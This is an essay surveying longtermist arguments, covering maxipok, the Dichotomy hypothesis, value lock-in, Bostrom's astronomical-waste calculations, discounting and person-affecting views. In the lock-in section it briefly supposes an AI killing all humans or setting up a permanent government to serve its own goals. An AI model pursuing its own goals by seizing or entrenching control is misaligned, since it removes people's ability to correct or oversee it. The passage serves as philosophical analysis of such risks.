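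In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill objected that the term "existential risk" blurs two ways of improving the future, making it last longer and raising its average value over time. He reserved "positive trajectory change" for the second. By this definition, preventing a permanent tyranny is a trajectory change, since humanity survives either way. Under the formula above, preventing it counts as existential impact if the tyranny is bad enough to be a catastrophe. Two people can therefore disagree about whether trajectory changes matter more than existential risk merely because they classify tyranny differently.

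### Three arguments for an all-or-nothing future

Maxipok would be a good guide if actions like forming the world government hardly ever arose. MacAskill and Assadi think its main defence is a claim they call Dichotomy, a stronger version of Bostrom's remark about very good and very bad futures. Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. It holds that, whatever we do, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero and the other at some high value. If we can shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, and differences within a cluster are comparatively tiny, then trajectory impact is always small, and the best action will be the one that most reduces existential risk, or very close to it.

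Dichotomy may seem implausible, because a dictator who took permanent control of the world could presumably make it anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what he wanted. But MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments that would support Dichotomy anyway.

MacAskill and Assadi first consider Bostrom's suggestion about convergence, which they interpret to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 percent. This might happen because people eventually discover what is right and do it, or because cultural evolution pushes all societies towards the same arrangement. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind. Evolutionary pressure also seems unlikely to determine the outcome, since future people will probably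 understand it and could coordinate to resist it.

A more interesting argument for convergence is based on wealth. People's desire for things for themselves tends to run out, but their desire to do good may not. Suppose someone's utility is ln *x* + *y*/1000, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral causes. She cares little about morality and will spend her first 1,000 units of wealth on herself. But each further unit adds more to her utility if she gives it away, so with a million units she will give away 99.9 percent. If nearly everyone has at least a weak preference for the good, a sufficiently rich civilization might devote nearly all its resources to it.

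MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires have no limit. A person may want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. One person's desire to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but if many people have it, their combined demand for wealth is unlimited. More importantly, moral preferences can be mistaken. People who want above all to honour their god may fill the universe with temples. The argument therefore shows at most that rich civilizations will spend heavily on their ideals, but Dichotomy also requires those ideals to be right.

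The second argument is that there may be an upper limit to how good a future can be. On a bounded version of total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is

V = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ),

where each *v* is one person's well-being and *f* is a function that always increases but never passes a fixed maximum. The hyperbolic tangent is an example. When total well-being is 2 on a suitable scale, it has already reached 96 percent of its maximum, so even ten times as much well-being adds less than 4 percent. If the limit is low enough, almost any flourishing civilization will come close to it.

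The idea that there is a limit to how good a future can be has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with an unspoiled Earth and very little animal suffering. Their common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But the limit must lie within a fairly narrow range to support Dichotomy. It must be low enough that most surviving civilizations get near it, yet high enough that the world is not near it already, since otherwise there would be little left to gain by preventing extinction.

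A limit on total value also, strangely, makes what we ought to do depend on how well distant alien civilizations are doing. If there are many of them, our own contribution moves the total only slightly along the curve. A curve is almost straight over so short a distance, so people who believe in the limit should act much like people who do not.

Bad futures are the biggest problem for the bounded view. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings who will suffer excruciating pain. Someone could build a technology that might painlessly end civilization before the suffering begins. If it didn't, there would be ten times as many sufferers. If that is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the painless ending is above 90 percent. (The paper says below 10 percent, apparently because the two probabilities were swapped.) They find this judgment fairly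 plausible, and since the number of sufferers could always be increased, they conclude that there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, some bad futures can be enormously worse than others, and making one of them less bad might be the best thing anyone could do. The view may even make human extinction look desirable. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and if a single utopia achieves nearly all the possible good, even a minuscule chance that somebody would fill all those systems with suffering outweighs that good. Someone who accepts this has no reason to follow maxipok.

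### How much better the best uses of resources might be

The remaining argument concerns what a civilization does with its matter and energy. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a kind of computer that generates pleasant experience as efficiently as possible. If valorium is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, a civilization that doesn't produce it achieves almost nothing compared with one that does. In their precise version of the hypothesis, uses of resources that are neither harmful nor close to the best have, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the most efficient uses.

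Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough depends on how good the likely uses of matter are, not on how many of its possible arrangements are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal fail to be a car, as MacAskill and Assadi remark, but that does not make General Motors likely to fail at building one. The evidence on how good the likely uses are is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of happiness that came with his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that experiences vary a good deal, though a thousandfold difference would take ten successive doublings.

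Research on perception suggests less variation in how good experiences can be. The perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound grows roughly with the logarithm of its physical intensity, and pleasant feelings may behave the same way. Different kinds of experience could still differ hugely in value. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

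MacAskill and Assadi also suggest consulting intuition about a choice between ten years of life as good as one's best experiences so far and a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and ten years of neutral experience otherwise. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than the best so far, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Most people will probably prefer the guarantee, but human intuitions may be a poor guide here. Death can end a person's chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time, so evolution made our worst pains more intense than our greatest joys. Other minds might be capable of far greater joys. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since both the surveys and the intuitions come from people who have only had human experiences.

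### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose some groups produce valorium, the best use of resources, and others build temples, which have little value by comparison. If the valorium producers hold 30 percent of the star systems, the future achieves roughly 30 percent of its possible value, and if they hold 31 percent, it achieves slightly more. Possible futures therefore need not fall into two clusters, one near the best possible value and one near zero. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before people settle space could slightly improve the whole long-term future, even if it prevented no existential catastrophe.

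One reader of the forum version of their argument thought division might have the opposite effect. With a vast number of independent groups, good and bad uses would average out, and nearly all futures in which humanity survives would have about the same value. Survival would then be the main thing to work on. But this assumes the groups are independent. If they inherit their values from a few founding powers, or if one set of rules determines who gets which star, then whoever influences the founders or the rules can shift the average.

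The other general objection is uncertainty. Nobody knows whether civilizations converge, whether value has a limit or how good valorium would be, and averaging a two-cluster distribution with others that are spread out gives a result that is no longer confined to two clusters. As an invented example, suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 20 percent and a surviving civilization is worth 1 whether or not it converges on the best path. One project reduces the chance of catastrophe to 19 percent, and another makes surviving civilizations 10 percent better, but only if they would not converge anyway. Someone who is 80 percent confident of convergence should still give the second project an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016, compared with 0.01 for the first. Trajectory changes can therefore compete with reducing existential risk even when convergence is likely.

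MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because much more may be at stake if Dichotomy is true. That would be a reason to act as if it were true, even while doubting it. Assessing this requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that and whether it makes sense. One method is to pick a benchmark, such as the badness of a stubbed toe, and assume it has the same weight in every theory. Under that method, a theory that counts valorium as a thousand times better than ordinary goods raises the stakes, and it may largely determine the result.

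Still more extreme theories will then dominate this one. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to the theory that valorium is a thousand times better, and a 1 percent probability to the theory that it is a hundred thousand times better. The first contributes 100 to the expected value of valorium and the second contributes 1,000. Unless confidence falls in proportion as the claimed value rises, the least probable theories determine the result. MacAskill and Assadi think this shows that the method gives too much weight to extreme views. Their conclusion is plausible, but it relies on a general difficulty with using expected value when the stakes are very large, which also affects some arguments for caring about the distant future.

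### How a difference could become permanent

Maxipok can be defended without Dichotomy. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay about good reflective governance, bases the rule on the idea that most effects of our actions wash out over time. Extinction and other existential catastrophes are exceptions because they are basins of attraction, conditions the world can enter but will not leave. If nothing else lasts, preventing them is the only way to improve the distant future.

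MacAskill and Assadi reply that anyone who thinks even global dictatorships fade away should aim only to prevent the extinction of civilization, which is narrower than maxipok. That aim would not even include preventing an artificial intelligence from killing all humans, if the AI then carried on its own civilization. More importantly, they think outcomes other than extinction can last. They define lock-in as civilization entering a condition it will almost certainly never escape, or coming close enough to be drawn into one, and they consider this at least as likely this century as extinction.

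It could happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a human can. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. A digital system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check its current goals against the original's. If people told such a system to enforce a constitution, it might do so indefinitely. An AI might also set up a lasting government to serve its own goals.

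Space settlement could also make the division of resources permanent. Attackers would have to cross immense distances between stars, and targets light-years away are hard to hit. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to seize. If these advantages let a group hold a star system against a much stronger enemy, the first allocation of territory may last as long as the territory is worth having. MacAskill and Assadi infer that each group's values would be locked in along with its territory. The military argument alone does not establish this, because people who are safe from invasion can still change their minds. A group would also need some internal means of preserving its values, such as the AI-enforced constitution.

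Earlier events can matter because they affect who is in control when these technologies arrive. A dictator who expects to rule for ten years might use those years to find a way to rule for twenty more, and if AGI appears in that time, he might make his rule permanent. Ordinary political events could therefore plausibly have very long-lasting effects, though this depends on forecasts about technology that nobody has been able to test.

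### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier written with Ord on how to define existential catastrophe, posted a series of replies to the forum version of the paper, *Against Maxipok* by MacAskill and Assadi (2026). In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objected to the phrase "if Maxipok is false". He argued that no rule of thumb is right every time, so Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might adopt, which a single case such as Strong World Government cannot show.

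Cotton-Barratt also thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen an unusually strong version of maxipok to attack. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible overall gain must achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. He was unsure he would have accepted this even when he broadly believed in maxipok, and he guessed that Bostrom would not have accepted the equally strong version of Dichotomy needed to support it. Before giving up maxipok, he wanted practical guidelines for finding better actions and an argument that following them would do more good on average. He did not think the paper had supplied that argument.

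This is a fair criticism of how much the paper establishes. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest working instead on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. But people who can't estimate a constitution's effect on the next billion years will find it hard to tell whether it meets that threshold. Beckstead had noticed a similar difficulty in 2013. Because few trajectory changes are predictable, he suspected that broad measures such as better education and political institutions might be the best way to bring about good ones. Bostrom replied that maxipok is compatible with broad measures, since it does not require people to reduce existential risk directly.

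Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggested that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. He accepted some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that will use it well and one that won't. If he is right about most cases, someone who follows maxipok will already be trying to prevent most of the lock-ins that worry MacAskill and Assadi. But the claim needs support. It would be true if only a few uses of resources were very valuable and most permanent arrangements missed them, which is close to the hypothesis about valorium that MacAskill and Assadi left open.

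### Surviving and choosing well

If good civilizations converged on the best path, survival would be enough, and nobody would need to plan how humanity should settle its values. Without convergence, a civilization can avoid every existential catastrophe and still make a mediocre choice that it can never revise. A dictator who refuses to listen to moral arguments could make such a choice, and so could a whole population that binds itself in advance to its present aims.

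In the earlier example of a government that can fix humanity's values now or leave them open, suppose again that today's values would secure 60 percent of the possible value and later ones 95 percent. Each policy has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so maxipok ranks them equally. But with fixing values now as the baseline, waiting has a trajectory impact of 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.315, or almost a third of the possible value. Waiting would remain worthwhile unless it reduced the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 percent to below about 57 percent.

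The timing of lock-in therefore matters even when no catastrophe is at stake. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements to slow the development of AGI, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them. Because delay is only useful if people use it well, MacAskill and Assadi also want to improve what eventually gets locked in, for instance by encouraging moral reflection beforehand and keeping any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. In a 2025 post in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, Cotton-Barratt described the problem as something of a race to have a good reflective process in charge before a bad one. He thought near-optimal futures come from having a good reflective process.

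Bostrom had moved towards a similar view in his reply to Beckstead. He thought a promising aim was to create a civilization that "can be entrusted to resolve normative uncertainty well" where an answer is possible, and to find widely acceptable compromises where it isn't. This aim requires considerably more than an OK outcome, and some ways of making humanity safe could undermine it. The strong world government removes the danger of bioterrorism by reducing moral diversity and increasing control over citizens. If people still have to work out what is valuable, they may need that diversity, and the lasting damage could be much greater than 5 percent.

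## Astronomical waste: why delay costs little next to extinction

Waiting for better values makes sense only if humanity doesn't lose too much by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that delaying space settlement loses an enormous number of possible lives, but argued that this loss is still small compared with never settling space at all. He began with the energy already going to waste. Stars are lighting and heating "empty rooms", and energy that could have supported happy lives is vanishing into black holes or turning into useless heat. Each year of delay therefore has an opportunity cost, which is all the lives that people could have lived on that year's energy.

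### The lives lost with each second

Ćirković (2002), an astronomer in Belgrade, had already used cosmology to argue for haste in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. He supposed that an advanced civilization would want its history to contain as many observer-moments (brief stretches of an observer's experience) as possible. He imagined a civilization whose astronomers see no limit to how far they can eventually travel, so nobody feels much urgency. They then discover that the expansion of space is accelerating and will carry distant regions permanently out of reach. Ćirković expected such a civilization to start spending much more on interstellar travel, and he thought real astronomers were making a similar discovery.

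Bostrom cited an estimate from Ćirković's paper that each century of delay in settling our supercluster loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential human lives. The estimate assumes that a civilization could use everything that now goes to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he made his own estimate from technologies that other people had at least worked out on paper.

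The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, a planet-sized computer running on the output of a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second or fewer, and Bostrom thought that simulating a person's surroundings would not take much more. The supercluster could therefore run

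10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each simulated person lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. There are about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds in a century, so this comes to 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion of them can live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³ at a time. Each second of delay then means about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, or, as he put it more cautiously, over ten trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

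### From haste to safety

The argument up to this point has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With advanced technology, the resources within reach could support a vast number of people, and those resources are now going to waste.
2. Those people would have lives worth living.
3. A worthwhile life adds the same value however many other people exist, and whenever they live.
4. Each second of delay in settling space therefore loses a vast amount of value.

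Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximize expected value should care much more about whether humanity settles space than about when. An existential catastrophe could prevent settlement entirely, and a settled civilization might have lasted for billions of years. People today, by contrast, can probably change its starting date by only years or decades. Taken alone, the estimate favors speeding up technology as much as possible, because bringing settlement forward by just one second would do as much good as creating all the lives in the estimate, and hardly any charity could match that.

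Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He didn't show his working, but a simple model gives the same figure. Let *p* be the probability that humanity succeeds, and let *T* be the number of years for which it could use the resources if it started at once. Suppose that a delay of *D* years raises the probability of success by Δ*p*, and that a successful civilization produces the same value every year. The delay is worthwhile if

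(*p* + Δ*p*)(*T* − *D*) > *pT*.

Multiplying out the left-hand side and rearranging gives

*D* < *T* × Δ*p* ÷ (*p* + Δ*p*).

If *T* is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent, the longest worthwhile delay is about 10.1 million years. Worse prospects for humanity justify a longer delay, because one percentage point is then a larger share of the total chance. An increase from 50 to 51 percent justifies a delay of nearly 20 million years, and an increase from 10 to 11 percent justifies about 91 million.

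The formula does not include the number of lives. On the estimate for simulated minds, a billion years would contain 10⁴⁵ lives, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 10⁴³ lives. Each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, so the losses would equal the gain after 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years. On the biological estimate, the numbers of lives are all smaller by the same factor, so the answer is again 10 million years. People who disagree about whether simulated minds have experiences can therefore agree about how to trade speed against safety.

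The vast numbers matter only when one compares settling space with something else, such as relieving poverty. Bostrom made that comparison too, and concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being. This conclusion is separate from the one about speed and needs stronger premises.

Bostrom exaggerated a little when he wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. With *T* at a billion years and *p* near 1, a ten-year delay reduces the expected value of the future by one part in 100 million. A project that caused such a delay and reduced existential risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would do more harm than good. Still, the risk reduction needed to justify the delay is very small, and advancing civilization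 is also hard. Ord estimates, in his chapter on humanity's long-term trajectory, that moving all of civilization forward by one year might take as much work as everyone alive could do in a year.

### The price of ten thousand years of thought

The same formula shows how much a long period of reflection must raise the chance of success to justify the delay. With *T* at a billion years and *p* near 1, spending 10,000 years on moral questions is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.001 percentage points. A million years would need a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that waiting adds no risk, and even a small yearly risk could easily cancel such small gains.

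Reflection could also justify the delay by making the future better instead of more likely. In the earlier example, today's values would secure 60 percent of the possible value and later ones 95 percent. If waiting left the chance of survival unchanged, it would be worthwhile as long as 0.95(*T* − *D*) exceeded 0.60*T*, which allows a delay of up to 368 million years. The gap between 60 and 95 percent is invented, but ten thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile even if it made the future only 0.001 percent better.

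The formula treats the end of civilization as a fixed date, so each year of delay at the beginning is a year lost. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord shows that the loss from delay depends heavily on this assumption. Some possible endings, such as the sun burning out, would come at the same time whatever humanity did, but others might come sooner if progress were faster. For example, if humanity will one day invent a technology that soon destroys it, advancing all progress by a year also brings that invention forward by a year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

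Bostrom was thinking of stars, which burn out regardless of when a civilization starts using them, so a fixed end date suits his argument. But if a civilization would last equally long whenever it began, it would lose none of its best years to delay. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should halve the expected loss from delay, which doubles the longest worthwhile delay. Bostrom's assumption may therefore overstate the loss from waiting.

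### Galaxies moving out of reach

Ćirković's reason for haste was the accelerating expansion of space, which the formula does not include. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much this adds to the loss from delay. The affectable universe is his term for the region we could still affect by sending something out at the speed of light. It is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, containing roughly 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one part in 5 billion.

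About three galaxies move beyond our reach every year, or thousands of stars every second. This loss is huge in absolute terms, but a delay can improve the prospects of all the galaxies that remain, so the loss should be judged as a proportion of the total. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) considered whether the receding galaxies call for a "grand strategy of haste" and decided that they don't, because the proportion lost each year is so small. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, or if it made spacecraft faster by the same proportion.

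The table lists the gains the formula requires alongside the share of galaxies lost. The galaxy figures are Ord's, except for the first, which is his yearly rate applied over 10,000 years.

| Length of delay | Gain in the chance of success needed to repay the lost time (*T* = 1 billion years, *p* near 1) | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.001 percentage points | 0.0002 percent |
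| 1 million years | 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 percent |
| 10 million years | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percent |
| 100 million years | 10 percentage points | 2 percent |

Delay leaves a civilization with less time and, separately, fewer galaxies. For a million-year delay, including the lost galaxies raises the required gain from 0.1 to about 0.12 percentage points. A billion years is also a low estimate of the time available, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If most of the value lies that far ahead, the lost time is negligible and nearly all of the loss comes from the galaxies. A gain of one percentage point would then make up for about 50 million years of delay, so Bostrom's figure of over 10 million holds easily.

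Even the waste Bostrom started from, unused starlight, may be less serious than it sounds. Stars give off less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. A civilization might convert 5.7 percent of matter's mass into usable energy by dropping it into black holes, so the starlight already lost would be minor. Computers might also do far more with the same energy in a colder universe. Ord calculates that the background temperature of space will be a trillion times lower in 500 billion years, which in principle would allow a trillion times as much computation. He warns that hardware may never work at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the idea. But if the idea is even partly right, a civilization should collect its resources early and use most of them very late, so a century's delay in using sunlight would not mean losing a century of lives.

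All these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Ord notes that the limits might not apply if the expansion were not accelerating. There might then be even less reason to hurry, as for Ćirković's astronomers before their discovery. Competition could give humanity more reason to hurry, but none of the calculations includes a rival who might take the galaxies during the delay. Bostrom did limit his estimate to one supercluster, partly because it is less certain that a larger region would still be mostly unsettled when humans arrived.

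### Adding up lives

Bostrom called the assumption that future lives would be worth living "weak", meaning undemanding. People commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. But being able to provide good conditions doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to, so the argument also needs a claim about what future people will care about. If the average life in a settled universe were worse than nothing, both sides of the inequality would be negative, making delay a benefit and extinction a smaller evil than survival.

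Bostrom next assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that nobody's well-being counts for less because many other people are also happy. His conclusion would still stand if this were true of only a significant part of what is good. Diversity, for instance, might matter and yet increase more and more slowly as the population grows.

The preference for safety over speed hardly depends on aggregation, which critics often treat as the weak point of the argument. Suppose the value of the future rises with the square root of the number of lives, so that a hundred times as many lives are only ten times as good. Losing 1 percent of the future then reduces its value by only about half a percent, while extinction still destroys all of it. The longest delay worth accepting to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point rises from about 10 million years to about 20 million, because the last few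 million years of lives now add the least value.

Valuing average well-being has a similar effect. Ord's framework allows for a view on which the value of each moment depends on the average well-being of the people then alive. On that view, filling 10¹³ solar systems with people no happier than we are would add no value at any given moment, so delaying it would lose nothing. But Bostrom's larger conclusion, that reducing existential risk outranks every other cause, is weaker if extra lives count for less, because it relies on the number of future lives being astronomical.

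### Discounting later lives

Time discounting, giving less weight to a benefit because it comes later, is a more serious problem for long delays. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting. The claim that delay wastes an enormous amount of value does hold, since numbers this large remain large even when heavily discounted, but the figure of 10 million years does not.

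Suppose that value counts for 0.1 percent less each year, and that a successful civilization lasts more or less indefinitely. A delay of *D* years then multiplies the value of success by e^(−0.001*D*). Raising the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent justifies a delay of only about ten years. A delay of 10,000 years divides the value of success by about 22,000, so greater safety could make up for it only if the chance of success had started below about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom's figure holds only if the discount rate is not much more than a ten-millionth of a percent per year.

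Most moral philosophers think the right discount rate is zero. Ord explains that economists have good reason to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer and gain less from each extra dollar, but that this reason doesn't apply to well-being itself. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when other people receive a benefit. Bostrom acknowledged that if our actions could affect infinitely many people, utilitarians may have to accept some discounting to get a definite total, but he set that possibility aside.

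Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend discounting future well-being. They agree that it would be absurd to call a later life less valuable in itself. But they think that just as a parent can reasonably care more about her own child without thinking the child more valuable than others, people can have reasons to care more about those closer to them in time. One of their reasons is equality. If later generations will be better off, it may be unfair to ask poorer people today to make sacrifices for them. This is reasonable while living standards are rising, but it gives no reason to keep discounting after growth has stopped. A civilization at technological maturity would not expect people in the year 20,000 to be richer than people in the year 10,000.

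Beard and Kaczmarek mention that the economist Nicholas Stern discounted by 0.1 percent per year for a different reason, which was the background risk that humanity will die out and never receive the benefits. If that risk continued forever, it would shorten the delay worth accepting, just as impatience does. But it may not continue, because, as Ord points out, a civilization spread over many stars and galaxies would survive disasters that could destroy a single planet.

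Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a preference for the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. Even if they are right, that preference weakens the case for delaying settlement. A catastrophe this century would kill people who count heavily at any plausible discount rate. A 10,000-year wait would postpone all the benefits of settlement for so long that even an annual discount rate of 0.1 percent would make them almost worthless.

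### Tiny probabilities and robust arguments

Bostrom's larger conclusion also requires people to act on very small probabilities. On the biological estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain 10³⁰ lives. An action that reduced the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the world's present population. Nobody could ever tell whether the action had made a difference, yet someone who simply maximizes expected value should prefer it to rescuing a million people for certain. Many people would take this as evidence that something is wrong with the method. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cited Bostrom as a precedent in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and argued that much weaker moral assumptions are enough to support priority for the far future, but they still devoted a section to the worry about tiny probabilities of enormous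 payoffs.

This worry applies less to the case for a long reflection. A gain of 0.1 percentage points is one chance in a thousand, and people routinely pay to avoid risks of that size. Even 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000, is not absurdly small when everything could be lost.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), objected to the quality of the evidence for Bostrom's claim. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in the claim and gave it some weight, but he thought it relied on detailed predictions about the distant future that were based on little more than speculation. He thought it would be irrational to let an argument he didn't consider robust dominate his beliefs and actions.

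Karnofsky also denied that accepting the argument would settle what to do. It seemed to him that people who took clear opportunities to do some good, such as the developers of the steam engine, had helped later generations more than people who acted on speculative theories about the far future. If so, someone who cares enormously about the future might still do best by helping people today. He also doubted that a vast future justifies the slogan "Minimize existential risk!" in any useful sense, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so almost anything that makes humanity more capable might reduce existential risk. Karnofsky still considered work on global catastrophes a promising area for philanthropy.

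His doubts are a good reason not to let existential risk dominate every list of priorities. But the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. As Ord observes about progress in general, we can tell from the record that it has improved people's lives so far, but not whether it has also brought humanity's end closer. If it has, the steam engine may not have been such a clear benefit to the far future.

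Karnofsky's doubts don't revive the case for haste either. If the predictions about settling the supercluster are wrong, neither extinction nor delay would lose anything astronomical. His point about robustness is a bigger problem for applying the break-even figures to reflection. A threshold of 0.001 percentage points is low, but nobody knows how to measure an effect that small, or even whether reflection's effect would be positive. Ten thousand years of argument might just as easily reduce the chance of success by the same amount, for instance by producing a persuasive but mistaken doctrine.

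### A theory of value taken for granted

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom worked out what a moral theory requires of people who already hold it. His argument also applies to people who value friendship, noble character or beauty alongside pleasure, provided that some important part of what they value adds up across people and times. These people would want very different things done with a galaxy, but Bostrom did not discuss how they should decide, or propose that humanity think about what is valuable before settling space.

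The paper is inconsistent about what success means. In the abstract, Bostrom defined safety as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", but in the argument itself he used his wider definition of existential risk. Colonization by miserable settlers, or by machines that feel nothing, would count as success under the first definition but not the second. Someone who cares only whether settlement happens has no reason to think about values first, unless doing so makes settlement more likely. On the wider definition, success depends partly on the settlers' values, so improving those values is one way to raise *p*.

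Using this arithmetic to defend moral reflection is awkward because Bostrom assumed total utilitarianism, and people who are certain of that theory have the least need to reflect on what is valuable. People who are uncertain can't assume it, but a delay of 10,000 years also loses little if extra lives have diminishing value, or if only the average matters. It loses much more if later benefits count for less, or on a person-affecting view, since people alive now would die before they could share in the benefits. Someone unsure about values would have to weigh these views against each other before agreeing to wait, which already requires a moral judgement that the reflection was supposed to inform.

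Delay loses little compared with extinction, but it does reduce the number of galaxies we can reach. Waiting a billion years would put about a fifth of them permanently out of reach, and after about 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group would remain reachable.

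## What delay costs people alive now

Waiting ten thousand years would leave nearly all the galaxies within reach, but nobody alive today would live to enjoy them. On a person-affecting view this matters a great deal, and even a much shorter wait for safety could deprive people alive today of most of what they stand to gain.

### Forty years or a billion

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. He first supposed that nobody now alive has any real chance of living long enough to use a significant share of the resources in space. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of the six billion or so lives under way in 2003. The total loss would be 240 billion years of life, but Bostrom put it in the same range as the losses from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would therefore be very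 important but would not override everything else, and such a utilitarian should work wherever she could contribute most.

But some people alive now might survive much longer than that. Researchers might learn to halt and reverse ageing, or technology as a whole might advance abruptly. Given the poor record of technological forecasts, Bostrom thought nobody should put the chance of such a breakthrough in our time below about 1 percent. If it let people live for a billion subjective years, a 1 percent chance of it would be worth ten million years in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise lose.

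This assumes that people would keep benefiting from such long lives and vast resources. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he argued that advanced technology might offer new ways of turning resources into well-being, such as greatly expanded mental capacities, and that it is far from clear that these benefits must decline sharply.

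People alive now have so much to gain from that future that, on a person-affecting view, extinction is bad mainly because they would miss it. But they would also miss it if they died of old age first. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the two dangers, though he did not try to calculate where the balance lies. He thought a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

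In 2002 Bostrom also considered a posthuman world that arrives smoothly but takes eighty years, too late for most people now alive. If that delay counts as an existential catastrophe, maxipok scores it the same as extinction. Following maxipok would then mean choosing a 20 percent chance of reaching the posthuman world within thirty years, with extinction otherwise, over a guarantee of reaching it in eighty. Few people would accept that choice. Even many who care mostly about people now alive would reject it, because extinction would kill their children and grandchildren.

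### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how the risk of building AI that greatly surpasses human abilities compares with the harm of delaying it. Bostrom compares building it to a heart bypass operation, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers had. The patient may die during surgery, but without surgery the disease will kill him. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but about 170,000 people already die every day, and it might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

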